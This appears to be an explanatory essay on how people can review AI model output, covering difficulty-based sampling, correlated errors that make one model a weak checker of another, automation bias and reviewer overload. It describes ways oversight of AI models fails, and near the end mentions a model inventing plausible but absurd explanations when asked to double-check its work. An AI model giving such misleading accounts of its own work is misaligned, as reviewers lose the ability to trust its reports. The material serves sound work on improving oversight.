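Suppose a model has produced 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain an error. Of the 1,000, 200 look hard to the reviewer, who has time to check 200. Assume for now that the reviewer catches every error in the outputs they check. If 40 of the errors are in the hard-looking outputs, the reviewer will find 40 by checking those. If errors are unrelated to how hard an output looks to the reviewer, the hard-looking outputs will contain about a fifth of them, so the reviewer will find about 10, as many as in a random sample of 200.

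The reviewer can find out which case holds by checking 100 randomly chosen outputs that look hard and 100 that look easy. The table shows how many errors a reviewer would find on average with each approach.

| Errors in the hard part | Found by checking only the hard part | Mixed sample, hard half | Mixed sample, easy half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 40 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 20 of 50 | 20 | 10 | 3.75 |
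| 10 of 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

A sample split evenly between hard and easy items lets a reviewer see whether errors are concentrated in the hard ones, because 20 errors in the hard half and 1 in the easy half is hard to confuse with 5 in each. If errors are concentrated this way, the mixed sample finds about 21 of them instead of the 40 that a sample of only hard items would find, but the reviewer then knows where to look in the next batch. If errors are unrelated to difficulty, both samples find about the same number.

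A correlation of 0.3 between difficulty for people and difficulty for the model would produce roughly the middle row, assuming both follow a bell curve. The grid puzzles had about that correlation. In such a case, it makes sense to check the part people find hard at a higher rate than the rest, but a reviewer who reads only that part will miss 30 of the 50 errors.

Reviewers who check only the hardest cases can miss most of a model's errors. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that physicians' first diagnosis was right in 63.9 per cent of the least complex cases and 36.7 per cent of the most complex, compared with 83.5 and 80.0 per cent for Doctorina, a clinical AI system. Doctorina missed about 16 of the 97 least complex cases, 8 of the 38 in the middle group and 3 of the 15 most complex. Someone who rechecked only the most complex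 cases would have found 3 of its 27 errors. With only 15 cases in that group, however, its true error rate there could be much higher.

Finding no errors in a sample of easy outputs doesn't show that the rest have none. If 10 of 800 easy outputs contain errors, a sample of 100 has about a 26 per cent chance of including none of the 10. Even if 22 contain errors, the chance of missing them all is about 5 per cent. A reviewer should therefore keep checking a few easy outputs in every batch and add up the results, restarting the count when the model changes.

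The comparison can also mislead if some errors are easier to catch than others, as anagram errors were for the people who checked answers for Zhou and colleagues. Suppose half the outputs in a sample are easy and half are hard, with 5 errors in each half. A reviewer who catches every error in the easy outputs but only half of those in the hard ones will find 5 errors in the easy outputs and an average of 2.5 in the hard ones, so the hard outputs will look safer than they are. Checking the hard outputs against a reliable source, or giving them to a specialist, avoids this.

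### Late work, trust and polish

In the failed agent runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues studied, the decisive error typically came early. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the early steps, and check such things as whether the agent is working in the right folder and what it has assumed without testing. Late steps deserve attention too, because earlier errors may have led to more. A late hour is a reason to read a tired reporter's copy more carefully, but for an agent's work the first error found is a better signal. The steps after it need a careful reading, and the rest of the job may need to continue in a fresh context.

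Managers also stop checking the routine work of people who have proved themselves on difficult work. Reviewers who do the same with a model are assuming that its errors follow the human pattern. A model's success on hard tasks is good evidence about how the same version will do on similar tasks given in a similar form. It is weaker evidence about routine work, so reviewers should keep some routine work in the sample they check, however well the model does on other tasks.

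A person in a hurry tends to leave traces, such as typing errors or an unfinished section, so a tidy document suggests that its author took care. The models in Akimitsu's study kept the form of their answers intact even when they got the problem wrong, so tidiness is little evidence that a model's answer is right. Visible faults are still a warning, since a program that doesn't run is wrong whoever wrote it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept automated advice, but notes that the studies it found did not test this directly.

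### A second model as checker

A second person catches errors because they know different things and notice different details. Asking the same model again doesn't expose the errors it repeats, but asking a different model can, unless that model makes the same errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33 per cent. In a second collection, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

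Comparing models' shared errors with random picking can overstate how alike the models are, because a tempting wrong option attracts solvers who have nothing else in common. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models seem to share an error. But a reviewer still needs the checker to catch a wrong option that tempts both models. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, each grader overrated those less accurate than itself, because it passed any wrong answer that it would have given too.

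*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of error agreement that extends the kappa of Geirhos and colleagues. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. In the simplest case, suppose two models are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions. By chance, they would both be right on 64 per cent and give the same wrong answer on 1.3 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so they would agree on 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, the measure is (0.800 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42.

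By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Nine models that graded other models' answers also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

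*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right only 75 per cent of the time but erred independently, their majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time, so shared errors can cancel most of the benefit of voting.

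*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Both kinds judged essays, chatbot replies and other work against set criteria. When the decision models were most confident but disagreed with human graders, the language models repeated 96.0 per cent of one's errors and 86.5 per cent of the other's. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 50 per cent. Passing uncertain verdicts to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Some of the models' apparent errors may be differences of convention, since most of the models marked more strictly than the people did.

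Other results are more encouraging. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that a checker from another model family often helped more than self-checking. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, this may be no more than chance, since two checkers that each err independently on 30 per cent of items would overlap by about 18 per cent (0.09 / 0.51). Models share more errors on tests than in open-ended work, perhaps because questions with few options leave few ways to be wrong.

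Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text produced by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one fresh review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than from its difference from the original. A lightweight outside model did no better than the original one.

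Because Song planted the errors, there was no particular reason to expect the original model to miss them. A more direct test for a reviewer is to collect errors that people have confirmed in a model's real output, perhaps from the mixed sample, and count how many a second model catches.

### Combining people and models

People may be better second checkers for a model because they tend to err in different places. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested this in medicine in *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*. The 2025 journal version drew on over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 short case descriptions, according to a release on Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. Adding a model to a group of people, or people to a group of models, improved the group's diagnoses, and groups of several people and several models did best. Zöller and colleagues attribute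 the gain to the different kinds of errors that people and models make.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* adds that the advantage was clearest on complex, open-ended questions. This may be because wrong answers to such questions vary, so agreement on the right one stands out. But the study simulated the groups, so no doctor had to decide whether to accept a model's advice. Combining answers also can't help when everyone is wrong. In the study that included Doctorina, five AI systems all missed the same eight cases out of 150, and for seven of those eight, no physician got the right answer either.

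In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's suggestions. Their 416 participants judged 3,957 items, such as factual claims and transcripts of agents at work, from tasks chosen because models still made many errors on them. The researchers took the most common answer of three people for each item. Unaided, people were right on 62.5 per cent of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models' errors. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent of items, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right on 78.0 per cent.

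Help from the model removed much of this advantage. Participants who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6 per cent of the items it got wrong, while unaided participants were right on 36.7 per cent. The aided participants did better on the items Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed and would not have revealed the loss. The researchers did not treat this comparison as a controlled experiment, but a second method with a different model gave much the same result.

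In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), choosing between the human and the model answer by confidence scored on average only 0.4 points higher than using the model alone. People corrected the model on just 8.9 per cent of items, and the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

A safer way to use the difference is to have people answer before they see the model's answer, and send any disagreements to a specialist. In the data from Shi and colleagues, this would expose at least 37 per cent of Sonnet's errors (12.7 of 34.7 points). But at least 28 per cent of all items would go to the specialist, and people would have to do every task themselves. That is worth the extra work for some diagnoses, but hardly for routine paperwork.

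### When reviewers accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

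Participants who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent, and those whose advice was altered in three cases scored 73.3 per cent. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from those three cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower on average. The trial had no group without advice, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from being misled and how much from not having good advice.

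The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a starker result with mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to earn the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

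Reviewers may also notice a problem and leave it in place. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings, and they caught larger errors more often. Yet they revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of cases where the AI's rating was wrong, hardly more than the 17 per cent where it was right. If the reviewer in the sampling example caught 44 per cent of errors, they would find about 18 in a hard part with 40.

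Reviewers also cannot rely on their sense of whether a model helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, accuracy improved for 65 after they used AI and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy did not change. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked less when they were in a hurry or the stakes seemed low. Some did this deliberately, while others realised it only afterwards.

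Reviewers may also benefit from making their own decision before seeing the model's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that performance on face matching fell steeply when the AI was wrong. It cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when it comes as a second opinion.

### When errors are rare

A better model makes fewer errors for reviewers to find, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In laboratory searches, the miss rate can rise from 10 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent just because targets become less common. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, mostly between searches where half the displays contained a target and searches where few did. When targets were rare, people became much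 more ready to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists showed no detectable advantage over novices. Small studies reported larger effects, so the average effect is probably somewhat too high.

Reviewers still miss fewer errors in total when the model is better. If errors fall from 500 to 20 in 1,000 outputs and the miss rate rises from 10 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent, the number of missed errors falls from 50 to between 6 and 8. This is a large drop, but smaller than the 25-fold drop in errors. The experiments used pictures, letters and shapes. Checking a contract or a program may differ, because the reviewer often doesn't know what an error will look like.

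Telling searchers after each item whether they were right makes them even more inclined to answer "nothing there", because the feedback nearly always confirms that answer. Planting known errors works better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. Mixing 50 extra displays that contained a T into the 250 real ones increased the share of real targets they found. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the planted ones.

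If this holds for model output, an employer who plants typing errors will mostly train reviewers to find typing errors, so the planted errors should come from the model's own confirmed failures. Planted errors also take up reviewers' time, and someone has to remove them before the work goes to a client. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen every image.

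### Reviewer load and breaks

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's chief technology officer wanted AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

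The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that people approved without comment stayed at about half, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Because the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, the number with a written human comment still rose by about two-thirds (0.21 × 3.1 / 0.39), but the number without one quadrupled (0.79 × 3.1 / 0.61).

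The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. Reviewers may also read a change carefully and then approve it without comment, and the study did not measure whether they were tired.

Public projects also have gaps in review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of agents' pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers may have read some without commenting. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was lowest, at under 30 per cent, for pull requests from people who run fleets of agents. But the same kind of contributor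 had a rate of only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents don't explain the whole gap.

AI can do part of the review, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no sign that this removes the difficulty of reviewing a large volume of code. A quarter of respondents used AI to decide which changes to focus on. If that AI is prone to the same errors as the model that wrote the code, it will direct reviewers away from those errors.

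Breaks should help people who review model output, even though they don't help the model. Reading hundreds of mostly correct outputs to find an occasional error resembles Mackworth's watch-keeping task, and even short rests can restore performance on such tasks. None of the reviewer studies above measured how detection changed over a session, so we don't know how often reviewers should take breaks. Becker and colleagues suggest that planted targets could show when a searcher's performance drops and a break is due.

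A reviewer who gets tired can also misjudge the model. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors in the first half of a session and 50 per cent in the second. A model with a constant error rate will then seem to improve during the session. Shuffling the outputs before review helps prevent people from mistaking the reviewer's fatigue for a pattern in the model's work.

### More humanlike errors or new checks

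Schneier and Sanders propose two lines of research. Developers could make models' errors more humanlike, for example by penalising a model more during training for errors that people find unintelligible. Developers and others could also build checks for the kinds of errors that models make.

If language models made humanlike errors, existing safeguards would work again. Reviewers could concentrate on the hard parts, and a model's success on hard tasks would justify trusting it with easy ones. Some of this seems feasible, since Do and colleagues trained small models to respond to a teacher's feedback more as a student should.

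A humanlike error can be harder to notice than a strange one because it may pass for a reasonable answer. Training could also make a model's errors look reasonable without making them rarer, because raters can penalise only the errors they notice. If models came to fail on the same items as people, human reviewers would lose the advantage that Zöller and colleagues found in mixed groups of people and models.

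These objections apply more to what errors look like than to which tasks they occur on. A model that made only obvious errors, and only on tasks people find hard, would serve reviewers best. Developers could move towards this by penalising errors on easy tasks most heavily, without making any error more plausible.

Reviewers can adopt new checks now, without waiting for developers. These include mixed samples, logs, planted errors, a capable second model, and the repeated, reworded questions that Schneier and Sanders recommend. Each takes time or money and catches only some errors. Schneier and Sanders warn that a model asked to double-check its work may invent a plausible but absurd explanation for it. Checks also go out of date. In spring 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's behaviour three times in about six weeks, so by April a sample from February would no longer have shown a reviewer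 where to look for errors.

Someone who has to review a model's work this week can use only the checks. If these are too slow or catch too few errors, the alternative is to follow Schneier and Sanders' other advice and confine AI decision-making to applications that suit its abilities. A mixed sample gives a reviewer some evidence of which applications those are.
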